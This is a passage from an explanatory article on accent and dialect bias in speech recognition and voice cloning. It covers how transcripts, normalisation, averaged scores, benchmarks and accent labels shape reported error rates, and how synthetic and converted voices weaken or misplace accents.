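| Chittagong | 6.6 hours | 63% | 93% | 85% |

Regions with more unfamiliar vocabulary tended to have higher error rates, before and after the extra training. The number of hours of data seems to matter less. The error rate fell by 14 points for Barishal, which had the least data, and by 12 for Sylhet, which had the most. These figures conflict with Dipto and colleagues' suggestion that Sylhet benefited from having the most data while Barishal gained little.

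Their explanation fits the dialect words better. In their small sample of about 50 such words per region, the recogniser got between 1% and 9% right before the extra training. It often wrote a similar-sounding standard word instead, or nothing at all. Afterwards it got between 16% and 53% right, with the best result for Sylhet.

These results don't show that the dialects are inherently hard to recognise. The model was retrained on only a few hours of speech per region, very little compared with the standard Bengali it had already learned. Some of the remaining errors may be due to spelling, because the retrained model often wrote something that roughly followed the sounds but didn't match the transcript. Spontaneous speech is also harder to recognise than read speech in any variety. Dipto and colleagues say they still have to test what causes the differences between regions.

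A more basic reason to doubt that distance is a complete explanation is that the distance between Newcastle English and London English is the same in both directions. It can put Newcastle speakers at a disadvantage only if the model learned London English first or learned it better. Distance determines how much of what a model learned from one variety is useless for another, and the amount of data determines how far the model can make up for that. A model can therefore perform well on a dialect close to the standard with few recordings of that dialect, but it needs many more for a distant one.

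### An experiment to separate the two

To test this, researchers could record equal numbers of people in London and Newcastle, in the same kind of conversation, and transcribe exactly what they say. They would then train the same recogniser design from scratch several times, keeping the total number of hours constant but making Newcastle speech 5%, 50% or 95% of the data. If a shortage of data is the whole problem, the gap should disappear at 50% and reverse at 95%. If the recogniser still makes more errors on Newcastle speech at 50%, something else must make that speech harder to recognise, perhaps greater variation between speakers.

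Repeating the experiment with dialects closer to London English and further from it would show how much distance matters when data is scarce, and repeating it with standardised captions would show how much such labels harm performance. For second-language accents, researchers would have to compare people with the same proficiency, such as Mandarin and German speakers with the same English test score. Learners' speech may also vary more than native speakers' speech, so the same number of hours of recordings might cover it less thoroughly.

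Yong and colleagues have done something similar on a small scale. They took a model already trained on many languages, trained it further on English from native speakers, and tested it on six second-language accents. With five hours of training speech, the error rate, counted in characters instead of words, was 15.7% when 15 Americans spoke for 20 minutes each and 17.3% when five spoke for an hour each. When a single American supplied all the speech, increasing it to 40 hours improved the model on American English, but its error rate on the second-language accents stayed at around 20%.

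Replacing some of the American speakers with speakers from countries such as Ireland and New Zealand made little difference. But the researchers replaced at most four of the 20 speakers, and always with other native speakers, whose accents may not help a model much in learning to recognise non-native accents such as Vietnamese.

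## How transcripts, scores and benchmarks decide what counts as correct speech

Someone says "she happy", leaving out the *is* as speakers of African American English can, and a recogniser writes "she is happy". Whether this is an error depends on the reference transcript:

| Reference transcript | Recogniser writes "she happy" | Recogniser writes "she is happy" |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim: "she happy" | 0% | 50% (one insertion, two words) |
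| Standardised: "she is happy" | 33% (one deletion, three words) | 0% |

When the reference transcript is standardised, a recogniser that writes exactly what the speaker said scores worse than one that standardises the speech. Developers make similar choices when they clean up transcripts for scoring, average the results and pick recordings to test on.

### Verbatim or standardised

Transcription companies sell "verbatim" transcripts, which keep *um*, repetitions and false starts, and lightly edited ones, which leave them out. Neither label specifies how to transcribe dialect grammar. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (Heuser, Kendall and colleagues, 2024) compares six transcripts of the same ten hours of speech from CORAAL, a public collection of interviews with African Americans. The linguists who built the collection made one transcript, human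 transcribers at the company Amberscript made another, and those at the company Rev made two, the second after a request that specified an African American accent. Rev's speech recogniser and Whisper produced the other two.

When the researchers scored the human transcripts against one another, the word error rates ranged from about 10% to 20%. Changing the reference transcript could move a recogniser's error rate by about 5 points, nearly a third of the 16-point gap Koenecke and colleagues found between Black and white speakers.

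Verbatim style accounted for the most differences, followed by grammar. Heuser and colleagues suspect that some of the grammatical differences come from Rev's style guide, which tells transcribers to "use English grammar conventions while maintaining the integrity of what was spoken". A transcriber who hears "she happy" could use that instruction to justify writing either "she happy" or "she's happy". The seven researchers, five of whom worked for Rev, suggest that the company clarify the guide and perhaps let customers choose how it transcribes dialect grammar.

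Letting users choose between standardised and verbatim transcripts makes sense because people use transcripts for different things. Someone dictating a job application may well want *she is happy*, while a linguist or a court needs the words as spoken. *Fairness of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) describes a tension between standardisation and pluralism in speech recognition, and argues that developers should treat diverse varieties as legitimate speech. That seems compatible with offering standardised text, as long as the user asks for it.

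Even the linguists' transcripts standardise some things. Mojarad and Tang explain that CORAAL's transcribers leave out *is* when the speaker does, but write *test* when the speaker says *tes'*. When they cannot tell whether a form is due to pronunciation or grammar, they use the standard spelling. Someone who says "he walk home yesterday", for instance, may have dropped the final sound of *walked* or used a past tense without an ending. The transcribers write *walked*, so a recogniser's *walk* counts as an error even though it may be accurate.

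Transcribers do have a good reason to use standard spelling however a word is pronounced, because reference transcripts that tried to record details such as dropped consonants would be unreliable. Mojarad and Tang had two people judge whether speakers had dropped the last consonant in each of 2,714 words. The two agreed on only 60% of the words, a score of 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

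### Whether transcribers understand the dialect

All these conventions depend on the transcriber hearing the words correctly. *Testifying While Black* (Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues, 2019) tested this with court reporters in Philadelphia, who write the official record of what people say in court. Court reporters need 95% or 98% accuracy for certification, depending on the organisation, but the certification test does not cover nonstandard dialects.

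According to VICE, 27 certified reporters each transcribed 83 everyday sentences spoken by nine native speakers of African American English. On average, they got 82.9% of the words right. Jones and Kalbfeld report in a blog post that the reporters got 59.5% of whole sentences right. Fair360 reports that errors in 31% of the transcriptions changed who was involved, what happened, or when or where it happened.

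According to Language Magazine, the reporters also failed 77% of the time to paraphrase what they had heard. They transcribed more than half the sentences correctly, so they must often have written the right words without understanding them.

The reporters' race, education and experience had no significant effect on accuracy. With only 27 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, but the result is a reason not to assume that a transcriber's race shows how well they know a dialect. Heuser and colleagues expected the request for an African American accent to bring in transcribers who knew the variety better, but the resulting transcript was closer to Rev's ordinary one than to any other. The two groups of transcribers followed the same style guide and may have overlapped.

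Reference transcripts are probably more accurate than the court reporters' transcripts, because the people who write them can usually replay the audio, while court reporters work at the speed of speech. If reference transcripts were only as accurate, a perfect recogniser would appear to have a word error rate of roughly 17%. If transcribers make the same mistakes in the training data, the recogniser will learn them.

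Researchers seldom report who listened to the recordings. Prinos, Patwari and Power (2024), in *Speaking of accent*, analysed 22 papers from 2022 that mention accent and speech recognition. Thirteen never mentioned a listener, and only one described the accent of anyone who labelled recordings. Prinos and colleagues recommend matching transcribers to accents they understand well. They also argue, plausibly, that poor transcripts could explain some of the gaps that other researchers attribute to a shortage of recordings, but they do not estimate how much.

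### What normalisation forgives

Before scoring, a program called a normaliser usually rewrites both the reference and the recogniser's output so that trivial differences don't count as errors. A common one for English comes from Whisper. According to Mintlify, a documentation site, this normaliser expands contractions and titles, turns spelled-out numbers into digits, and changes British spellings to American ones. It also turns *gonna* into *going to*. Hugging Face (2022), which hosts the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking of recognisers, copied most of its normaliser from Whisper's.

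The rules treat some informal speech as equivalent to the full standard form, but not these dialect forms:

| Speaker says | Recogniser writes | Errors after normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| I'm gonna go | I am going to go | 0 |
| my favourite | my favorite | 0 |
| she's happy | she is happy | 0 |
| she happy | she is happy | 1 |
| are yous coming | are you coming | 1 |
| me life | my life | 1 |

Speakers of African American English leave out *is* only where it could be contracted, so *she is*, *she's* and *she* are three versions of the same thing, but the normaliser merges only the first two. In Serditova and Tang's Newcastle study, a normaliser like this would remove most of the 21 spelling errors but none of the 294 cases in which the recogniser replaced a dialect form with a standard one.

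Adding dialect forms to the normaliser's list would cause problems. If the normaliser merged *yous* with *you*, a recogniser that always wrote *you* for *yous* would score better with the same transcripts. Merging *be* with *is* would be worse, because it would hide the difference between a chest that hurts regularly and one that hurts now.

Scoring twice, once against a verbatim transcript and once against a standardised one, would avoid this problem, though the second transcript adds to the cost. A recogniser that turns "she happy" into "she is happy" has a 50% error rate on the first score and 0% on the second, so it has understood the speaker and standardised the grammar. One that writes "she hippie" does badly on both. Blaschke and colleagues scored recognisers on Bavarian stories this way.

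### What an average hides

Once a developer has counted the errors, the usual next step is to average them over a whole test set. This favours the larger group, just as averaging the loss does in training. Suppose that 95% of the speech has an error rate of 5% and the other 5% has an error rate of 25%, so that the average is 6.0%. A developer could improve on this in very different ways:

| | Majority (95% of speech) | Minority (5% of speech) | Ordinary average | Average with equal weight for each group |
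|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 25% | 6.0% | 15.0% |
| Halve the minority's error rate | 5% | 12.5% | 5.4% | 8.8% |
| Cut the majority's by 0.66 points | 4.34% | 25% | 5.4% | 14.7% |
| Cut the majority's to 3.5%, double the minority's | 3.5% | 50% | 5.8% | 26.8% |

Even the last version has a better ordinary average than the starting point, although it now gets half the words wrong for the minority. Weighting the groups equally would expose the problem, but that average depends on how the developer divides people into groups, so it is simpler to publish each group's error rate.

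Real test sets can be even more lopsided. Metzger and colleagues point out that VoxPopuli, a multilingual speech collection, has about 1,800 transcribed hours, of which 29 are accented English. If a recogniser's error rate on those 29 hours rose from 10% to 40%, its average for the whole collection would rise by only about half a percentage point. Whisper's developers reported results for the English part separately, but Meta's developers tested MMS on Common Voice as a whole.

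Markl and McNulty make a similar point about the study by Koenecke and colleagues. A single error rate for all speakers would have been about 27%, assuming equal amounts of speech from each group. Readers might have blamed the high rate on the difficulty of transcribing conversation, and they would not have seen the gap between Black and white speakers.

### Which speech gets into benchmarks

A benchmark is a test that many developers use to compare their systems. Metzger and colleagues read the technical reports for the 16 recognisers in their study, which belong to ten model families, and listed every benchmark the developers had used for English. They counted 61 evaluations, 12 of which used a benchmark designed to include several accents. Their table lists no such evaluations for four of the ten families: Microsoft's WavLM and Meta's MMS, SeamlessM4T and Omnilingual.

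By contrast, developers of seven of the families tested them on Fleurs, a multilingual benchmark recorded by "native" speakers of each language. When Metzger and colleagues inspected its English recordings, they heard Mainstream US English. A benchmark can therefore cover many languages and still include hardly any variation within English.

The figure of 12 leaves out Whisper's evaluation on CORAAL, which is entirely African American speech, and this is slightly unfair to developers. But the figure also includes any use of a benchmark with several accents, even if the developers published only one average for it, which works in their favor.

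Markl and McNulty's case for calling such choices an unwritten language policy goes roughly as follows:

1. A language policy need not be an official document. Habits and conventions about which variety people use for which purpose can have the same effect.
2. Selecting a variety for a purpose is a central part of any language policy, and developers do this when they choose recordings to train and test a recogniser.
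3. Some established benchmarks represent English speakers badly. TIMIT, from the late 1980s, has 630 speakers from eight American dialect regions, but most of them worked for Texas Instruments, the company that recorded them. It has too little African American English, as does Switchboard, a collection of phone calls from around the same time.
4. People expect a benchmark to represent the task as a whole. If a variety is missing from it, developers may not notice that their system fails on that variety, and the failure does not hurt their score.
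5. Developers who still choose these benchmarks are therefore favouring some varieties over others, whether or not they mean to.

Sometimes the preference is explicit. Markl and McNulty retell the story of a researcher on Apple's voice assistant Siri who asked a supervisor in 2015 why African American English was not a priority when Singaporean English was. The supervisor replied that Apple products were "for the premium market". One person's recollection is weak evidence about the industry, but it is an example of somebody choosing which variety to prioritize by its speakers' supposed buying power.

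Developers could reply that benchmarks follow the available data and the intended users, and data is indeed scarce. Metzger and colleagues found 39 datasets with several accents but could use only four. Others lacked accent labels or native speakers for comparison, were too noisy, or had owners who had not yet granted access. Markl and McNulty concede that the creators of the old collections had narrow research purposes and probably did not expect people to still be using the data thirty years later. They also accept that an unrepresentative benchmark can be useful for comparing new systems with old ones, as long as nobody takes the score to show more than that.

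This reply explains how the benchmarks became so narrow, but does not show they are harmless. It is strongest against the fifth step, since a developer with no usable recordings of a variety has little choice. That excuse is weaker for African American English, because CORAAL is public and OpenAI was already using it in 2022. The appeal to intended users is also partly circular. As Prinos and colleagues note, fewer people will use a product that works badly for their accent, which leaves the company with fewer such customers to test for.

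The fourth step is harder to establish. Metzger and colleagues found larger setbacks for minority accents than for the standard one, as one would expect if developers weren't checking performance on minority accents. But accents that are rare in benchmarks are often rare in training data too, and either shortage could cause the setbacks. Adding scores for some accents to the Open ASR Leaderboard, while leaving out others that are equally rare in training data, could help separate the two causes. If the added accents then improved faster, that would be good evidence that benchmarks affect performance independently of training data.

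Markl (2025), in *Defining language and managing its use*, extends the argument from benchmarks to finished products. Markl treats language technologies as themselves a form of language management, because they affect how people speak at work and which ways of speaking they value.

### What accent labels leave out

Separate error rates are only as informative as the labels used to group speakers. Like "Indian", the label "African" covers speakers as different as a Nkore speaker from Uganda, a Yoruba speaker from Nigeria and a South African who grew up speaking English.

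A broad label, like a broad average, can hide differences between groups of speakers. If a test of "African" English had 51 recordings of equal length, 40 from Nigerians with an error rate of 10% and 11 from Ugandans with an error rate of 40%, the overall error rate would be 16%. With 11 Nigerian and 40 Ugandan recordings, the same recogniser would have an error rate of 34%. A reader who sees only the label could mistake a change in the speakers for a change in the technology.

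Prinos and colleagues recorded how their 22 papers divided speakers, with some papers using more than one method:

| Basis for dividing speakers | Papers |
|---|---|
| Region or nationality | 10 |
| Native or non-native | 8 |
| First language | 4 |
| Race | 2 |
| None given | 2 |

None of the papers defined accent. Twenty treated one accent as the default, but only three named it, and six described some speakers as having no accent. If a paper compares "accented" with "native" English without specifying the accents, readers cannot tell whether the system worked well for Californians, Glaswegians or both.

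Only six of these papers focused on how well systems handle different accents, so specialists may be more careful. But Markl and Lai (2023), in *Everyone has an accent*, found similar habits at Interspeech, a leading speech technology conference. Of 66 papers on accent variation that used the word "accented", only 12 named the accent in the title. They suggest that papers include standard language tags, among other details. These would help, although a tag such as "en-IN", for English in India, narrows the accent down only to a country.

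Coarse labels may persist partly because they suit so many purposes. Reid and Williams describe accent categories as flexible enough for different groups to use, such as engineers who want to filter a dataset. Very fine labels make each group of speakers smaller, so its error rate is less certain. A sensible compromise is to record first language, places lived and age of learning English separately, and combine groups only when they are too small to analyse on their own.

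Ethnic labels are the right ones for detecting disparities between ethnic groups, which accent labels could miss. If a bank's phone system makes twice as many errors for Black customers as for white ones, that is a reason for concern whatever the linguistic cause. Markl and McNulty point out that in 2022 Common Voice collected no information on ethnicity and did not offer African American English as an accent.

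Ethnicity does not reveal how somebody speaks. Many African Americans do not use African American English, and those who do speak it differently in different places. CORAAL's interviews come from seven places, including Detroit, Atlanta and the small town of Princeville in North Carolina. An error rate for "Black speakers" averages over this variation, so it cannot show whether a recogniser has trouble with habitual *be*, a regional vowel or a poor microphone.

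Prinos and colleagues also found that the two papers with racial categories used them only for Black speakers. One contrasted African American English with "Southern American English", a label that sounds purely regional but usually refers to white Southerners. Recording both ethnicity and region for every speaker would avoid this asymmetry and would have made the 2020 comparison by Koenecke and colleagues easier to interpret.

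### What a better report would contain

A developer's report should give an error rate for each variety, including the standard one, and say how many speakers it rests on. The number of speakers usually matters more than the number of recordings, because people with the same accent can differ a great deal. If each person supplies plenty of speech, the margin of error for a group's average is roughly

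$$t \times \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the speakers' error rates, $n$ is the number of speakers, and $t$ is a multiplier that depends on $n$. Suppose that $s$ is 10 percentage points. With five speakers, $t$ is about 2.8 for a 95% interval and the margin is about 12 points either way. With fifty speakers, $t$ is about 2 and the margin is about 3 points. Another hundred sentences from the same five people would hardly help.

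The report should also include spontaneous speech for every variety. Metzger and colleagues note that developers often test US English in several settings, both read and conversational, but tend to use fewer settings for any other accents they include. The reports on OWSM and Qwen, for example, tested them only on sentences that Common Voice volunteers had read aloud. Such a test can reveal trouble with a Newcastle vowel, but probably not with dialect words such as *aye* or *wor*.

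A transcript can also serve its purpose despite a high word error rate, as the Glaswegian's message to the sisters did. In *Context-sensitive evaluation of automatic speech recognition*, Markl and Lai recommend evaluating groups of speakers separately, examining the errors themselves and fitting the evaluation to the context in which people will use the system. For a phone assistant, that could mean checking whether a message went to the right person and kept its meaning.

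Task success can hide problems too, because people work hard to make recognisers understand them. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) analysed survey responses from 215 speakers of underrepresented dialects in four parts of the United States. Participants described switching to another variety and pronouncing words with exaggerated care. The survey had no comparison group of mainstream speakers, so it cannot show how much more effort these participants make than other people. Still, a log that records only completed tasks would count a message as a success even if the speaker needed four attempts and a different accent to send it. A better measure would be how often speakers of each variety succeed on the first attempt while speaking as they normally do.

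## How synthetic voices lose or misplace accents

A voice agent usually speaks in one of several stock voices that a company offers. Voice cloning imitates a particular person from a short recording, for example to dub a film or help somebody who can no longer speak. With either kind of voice, the accent can come out weaker than it should, which is called accent attenuation, or the voice can have an accent that doesn't belong to the speaker.

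### From text and a short recording to speech

Chatterbox, an open voice-cloning system from Resemble AI, is a fairly typical example. Kukanov and Chai (2026), in *Singlish, Can or Not?*, describe its main parts. A voice encoder condenses the recording into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that describes the voice as a whole. A model much like a text language model takes the embedding, the new text and about three seconds of the recording, and predicts a sequence of speech tokens. Each token is a code for a short stretch of sound, and there are roughly 25 for each second of speech. A decoder then turns the tokens into audio.

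Much of a synthetic voice's accent depends on the step from text to tokens. Suppose a woman from Newcastle clones her voice and has the clone read "I'll bring the bikes". The spelling of *bikes* doesn't show how she pronounces it. If her recording has no word with that vowel, the model has to infer the pronunciation from her other sounds or use the one most common in its training data. Even if the recording includes the vowel, the model has to treat it as part of her accent and carry it over to *bikes*.

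When Kukanov and Chai adapted another system, CosyVoice 3, to Singapore English, they found a hint that this step matters most. Retraining the part that turns text into speech tokens changed the accent most noticeably. Retraining the next part made no difference they could hear, and retraining the last part, which produces the final audio, added static. They judged this by ear from five examples, so it is only a rough indication.

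A second difficulty is separating a speaker's voice from their accent. Most people in a training set speak with one accent throughout, so training does little to teach a model which features come from a speaker's vocal anatomy and which from growing up in a place like Newcastle. This can also cause the opposite error, where a clone keeps the speaker's accent in another language. If a Korean actor's clone dubs a film into English, it may have a Korean accent that the producers don't want.

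*Region-Aware Masking for Accent-Robust Cross-Lingual Text-to-Speech* (2026) traces this leakage partly to how some cloning models learn. Developers hide part of a recording, and the model learns to fill it in from the text and the surrounding audio. Copying the pronunciation in the surrounding audio works well if it is in the same language and accent as the hidden part, but badly when the recording is in Korean and the new text is in English.

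Developers can make a model give more weight to the text and less to the recording, but then the clone sounds less like the actor. *Accent Analogy Guidance* (Cho and Lee, 2026) presents a way to reduce this trade-off. The model produces one artificial voice in both languages. Because the voice is the same, the difference between the two results is mostly accent, which the method subtracts from the actor's clone. On the model OmniVoice, this kept speaker similarity at 0.29, compared with 0.02 for simple reweighting with an equally good accent. The method brought no gain on another model, X-Voice, and a language model, rather than people, judged the accents.

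Yang and Hansen (2026), in *Activation Steering for Accent-Neutralized Zero-Shot Text-To-Speech*, also weakened a clone's accent while largely preserving the voice, by adjusting the model's internal activity as it generated speech. Voice and accent are therefore separable to some extent. But these methods are for people who want to get rid of an accent, and the woman from Newcastle wants to keep hers.

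### Stock voices with the wrong accent

In *It's not a representation of me*, Michel, Kaur and colleagues (2025) tested two commercial services, Speechify and ElevenLabs. They generated 58 stock voices that the services labelled as American, British, Australian, African or Indian. Each of 250 online participants listened to five voices and picked the accent they heard from the same five options. Participants didn't know that they were hearing only voices labelled with their own accent. The table shows how often their choices matched the label.

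| Label | Speechify | ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|
| American | 98% | 100% |
| British | 90% | 82% |
| Australian | 81% | 0% |
| African | 78% | 10% |
| Indian | 67% | 12% |

When listeners disagreed, they generally thought the voice was American or British. So an Australian who picked an "Australian" voice from ElevenLabs would probably have got one that no Australian in the study recognised as Australian.

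The researchers also asked listeners to rate the voices for naturalness and intelligibility, and found no significant difference between accents. But most people who rated ElevenLabs' "Indian" voices thought they were listening to an American or a Briton, so their ratings are weak evidence of how well the service produces Indian-accented speech.

The percentages for ElevenLabs are based on only six voices per accent. All its "African" voices were Nigerian, and a listener from Kenya might not have recognised their accents even if they were accurate. The study also can't show whether ElevenLabs mislabelled its voices or the voices lost their accents when reading new text. The company's default model at the time dated from 2023, so its current voices may be better.

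Cloned voices did better. Michel and colleagues cloned the voices of speakers from the Speech Accent Archive, and another 250 people compared the clones with the recordings. They rated how well each clone imitated the accent on a scale from 1% to 100%, giving Speechify an average of 69% and ElevenLabs 78.5%, with little variation between accents. The share of listeners who found the clone more natural than the recording also did not vary significantly by accent.

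One reason for caution is that the researchers sorted speakers by country of origin, although most people in the archive are immigrants. Someone who left Australia as a child may have had little Australian accent for a synthetic voice to lose. *RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open cloning models on 12 accents. Results varied by accent, but four accents had only one speaker each, so the paper rightly does not rank the accents.

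Speechify's stock voices matched their labels better than ElevenLabs' did, but ElevenLabs made better clones. So a company that does well with one kind of voice may do badly with the other.

### Hearing one's own clone

Michel and colleagues also cloned the voices of 26 people with the same five accents, each from a one-minute recording, and then interviewed them. Eight felt that Speechify had neutralised their accent (three British, two Indian, two African and one American), and another five said it had given them the wrong accent. People who complained about ElevenLabs tended to say the opposite, with six finding their accent overdone or somehow filtered. Eight people said their ElevenLabs clone was indistinguishable from their recording.

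Some participants had stronger feelings about the voice assistants they already knew. One Indian participant had tried an assistant's Indian voice and gone back to the default. The assistant offered only one Indian accent, which other people would recognise as Indian but which sounded nothing like the participant's own. "It sometimes does feel like, you know, somebody's mocking you," the participant said. An African participant concluded that the developers had built such systems "with some other people in mind".

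Not everybody wanted an accurate copy. A few participants considered using a clone for work, such as giving a presentation, and liked the Speechify version because it sounded polished and had a weaker accent. About half the responses favoured a robotic clone, because people could tell that it wasn't human. The researchers recruited some participants through their own contacts, and the group was probably more international than most speakers, so these proportions may not hold more widely. The responses still suggest that a weakened accent can be welcome if the speaker has chosen it.

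### Easier to understand, but less like the speaker

The crowdworkers' ratings suggested that clones copy different accents about equally well, but a study of Mandarin found a difference. In *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used ElevenLabs, MiniMax and AnyVoice to clone the voices of 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 with heavy regional accents. Each system had about 20 seconds of speech from each person. Each clone then said three sentences that the person had also recorded, so that listeners could compare the two versions.

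The 67 listeners rated clones of accented speakers as less similar to the originals than clones of standard speakers. The difference was significant for MiniMax and AnyVoice but not for ElevenLabs, whose clones sounded less like the originals overall. Listeners also found the clones easier to understand than the real recordings, and this gain was larger for accented speakers.

Yang and colleagues suggest that cloning moved the accented speech towards pronunciations that more people find easy to understand, which removed part of what made the speakers recognisable. This is plausible, but they didn't ask listeners how strong the accents were, so they can only infer from the other two ratings that the accents weakened.

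Developers usually check a clone with software. A speaker-recognition model turns each recording into an embedding, and the distance between two embeddings shows how different the voices are. Even two genuine recordings of one person are some distance apart, so Yang and colleagues subtracted that baseline:

$$\text{divergence} = d_{\text{original, clone}} - d_{\text{original, original}}$$

With ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used speaker-recognition model, the average distance between original and clone was 0.491 for accented speakers and 0.416 for standard speakers. But the accented speakers' own recordings were also further apart, at about 0.417 compared with 0.337. Subtracting these distances from the first pair leaves nearly equal differences of 0.074 and 0.079. The researchers got this result with all five models they tried. A developer who relied on the adjusted scores would conclude that cloning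 worked equally well for both groups, although listeners could hear a difference.

The main weakness of the study is that the two groups came from different collections of recordings. The accented speech comes from a collection described as conversational, while the standard speech comes from one made for speech synthesis. People speak less clearly in conversation, so a clone that reads the same words from a script may sound clearer and less like the original, whatever the accent. Yang and colleagues chose clear recordings of similar length, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A better test would be to record people who speak both standard Mandarin and a regional variety of it, and clone their voices in each.

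The researchers also excluded listeners from the same broad dialect region as the accented speakers. That makes sense for measuring how outsiders hear the clones, but people from the speaker's home town might not have found the originals hard to understand, and might have noticed more of what the clones had lost.

### Finding where an accent goes wrong

In October 2026, Zhong, Ross and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh published *Beyond Utterance-Level Speaker Similarity*, which tests cloned accents with listeners from the speaker's own region. They recorded one man and one woman each from Scotland and Australia, then cloned each voice with two open systems, F5-TTS and MaskGCT. Listeners compared each clone with the speaker's own recording of the same sentence, rated the voice and the accent separately, and marked the parts of words, roughly syllables, where the accent differed. For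 example, most of them marked a difference in *futile*, which the speaker had rhymed with *tile*.

The researchers also included SPARC, a system that rebuilds an existing recording from the movements of the speaker's mouth. SPARC uses the speaker's own pronunciation of the sentence, while the cloning systems have only the text and a recording of the speaker saying something else. The table gives the average accent rating out of 5 and, in brackets, the share of syllables that listeners marked.

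| Voice | F5-TTS | MaskGCT | SPARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish woman | 2.0 (24%) | 2.5 (24%) | 3.9 (17%) |
| Scottish man | 2.1 (23%) | 2.5 (23%) | 3.6 (18%) |
| Australian woman | 3.1 (18%) | 2.9 (20%) | 2.8 (16%) |
| Australian man | 2.8 (22%) | 3.2 (22%) | 3.1 (20%) |

The Scottish clones have clearly worse accent ratings than SPARC's versions, which is consistent with accents being lost when text is converted to sound. But with only two Scottish voices, each rated by different people, this is weak evidence that Scottish accents in general are harder to clone than Australian ones.

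The Australian woman's results show why the marks are useful. SPARC reproduced her voice very poorly, scoring 1.1 out of 5 for speaker similarity, and it also had the lowest accent rating of the three systems. But listeners marked the fewest syllables in SPARC's version, so her accent was probably preserved quite well. People evidently find it hard to ignore the voice when judging the accent. Across all the recordings, the two ratings had a correlation of 0.71, even though listeners were told to judge them separately.

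None of the seven automatic measures the researchers tried predicted well which syllables people would mark. The best correlations were only 0.22, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For whole sentences, one of the Voxlect dialect classifiers did better, with a correlation of 0.46 between its scores and the number of marks. Clones that ECAPA-TDNN scored as closer to the speaker tended to have somewhat worse accent ratings.

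Part of the problem is that listeners agreed only weakly on what to mark, with agreement between 0.18 and 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance. The instructions also encouraged them to mark three to seven syllables in most sentences, which probably made good and bad clones look more alike than they were. Zhong and colleagues kept 47 of the 60 participants, excluding those who marked far too much or too little or who nearly always gave voice and accent the same rating.

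Strangers may take a cloned voice for human and miss errors that matter to the person it copies. Zhong and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people could tell recordings of themselves from synthetic copies 87% of the time, mainly by accent and rhythm.

### Retraining on Singapore English

If synthesisers lose accents because they have learned too few pronunciations, more recordings should help. Kukanov and Chai tested this in July 2026 with Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Singlish has its own grammar and pronunciation, and words such as *lah* and *lor* that speakers add to show their attitude. Before retraining, voice clones of Singlish speakers kept these words because they were in the text. But the clones often lost the speakers' rhythm and sounds.

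The researchers retrained Chatterbox and CosyVoice 3 on about 34 hours of conversation by 50 Singaporeans. They tested the systems on new sentences from those 50 people and on 42 people whose speech was not used in training. An accent classifier compared each clone with the real speaker saying the same words, and a score of 1 means a perfect match. The last two columns cover only the 50 speakers used in training.

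| | Accent similarity, training speakers | Accent similarity, new speakers | Predicted naturalness (out of 5) | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 1 | 1 | 2.50 | 17.3% |
| Chatterbox | 0.51 | 0.47 | 3.34 | 11.5% |
| Chatterbox, retrained | 0.64 | 0.56 | 2.75 | 15.4% |
| CosyVoice 3 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 3.33 | 19.2% |
| CosyVoice 3, retrained | 0.60 | 0.55 | 3.24 | 14.7% |

Accent similarity rose for both systems, but much more for Chatterbox. The improvement for new speakers suggests that the systems learned something about Singlish in general and didn't just memorise 50 voices.

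The naturalness scores come from software trained mostly on clean studio recordings, which gave real Singaporeans the lowest score of all. Retraining lowered Chatterbox's score, bringing it closer to theirs. A developer who used the score to choose between the two versions would pick the one with less of a Singlish accent.

Word error rate has a similar problem. Before retraining, Chatterbox's clones were easier for a recogniser to transcribe than the real speakers, even though the recogniser had extra training on Singlish. Retraining made the clones harder to transcribe. In the Mandarin study, too, clones were easier to understand than the real speakers. The real speakers in both studies were recorded in spontaneous conversation, so accent probably explains only part of the difference.

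The accent scores are hard to interpret because no Singaporean listeners judged the clones. Kukanov and Chai also compared each clone with the recording it imitated. Before retraining, CosyVoice 3 scored 0.637 on this comparison, slightly higher than the 0.628 for two genuine recordings of the same person. Retraining lowered its score to 0.620. Either CosyVoice 3 had flattened the accent less than the researchers conclude, or the classifier also responds to other things, such as the microphone. Automatic measures matched listeners' judgments poorly in the Edinburgh study, so these results are promising but don't yet show that a Singaporean would hear the improvement.

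### Accent conversion in call centres

Some companies weaken accents on purpose. Accent conversion software changes a person's pronunciation during a call, usually so that an agent in India or the Philippines sounds more American or British. In *The AI startup erasing call center worker accents*, the journalist Wilfred Chan (2022) describes trying it on a call to Bangalore, where a man with an Indian accent switched on the software and then sounded like Chan's friends in Brooklyn. Chan noticed a hint of the processing only after a few more sentences.

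The software on that call came from Sanas. Its co-founder Shawn Zhang says in Canadian HR Reporter's *'The goal is not to erase accents'* (2026) that the software analyses speech sound by sound and replaces the pronunciation within about 200 milliseconds, while trying to preserve the pitch and character of the voice. It doesn't change the words. According to Smart Customer Service's *Krisp Brings Customer Accent Conversion to Call Centers*, the company Krisp now also converts customers' accents for the agents, many of whom work in a second language.

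Zhang's argument for the software begins with a friend in a call centre whose ratings and pay suffered because customers complained about his accent. Sanas reports shorter calls, fewer customers hanging up in frustration, and happier agents, including some who were sceptical at first. It also presents the software as protection from verbal abuse. TELUS Digital, an arm of the Canadian phone company Telus, uses similar software from Tomato.ai and says that both customers and agents want clarity.

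These benefits are plausible, and the Mandarin study gives some indirect support, since outsiders found cloned speech easier to understand. But the reports of them come from companies that sell or use the software, and Canadian HR Reporter gives no figures. Companies could easily test the benefits by switching the software on for randomly chosen calls and counting how often customers ask agents to repeat themselves.

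In *Accentism for profit?*, the linguists Babel and Cardoso (2026) doubt that comprehension is the real problem. They point out that the strength of an accent poorly predicts how well people understand it, and that listeners understand an accent better as they hear more of it. Many Indian and Filipino agents also grew up speaking English. Babel and Cardoso ask why, if the aim is clarity, there is no sign of companies using the software on agents from Newfoundland or Quebec. A former call-centre worker in Bangalore, quoted in Language Log's *A new voice morphing application*, likewise doubted that anyone would neutralise a Scottish or Irish accent.

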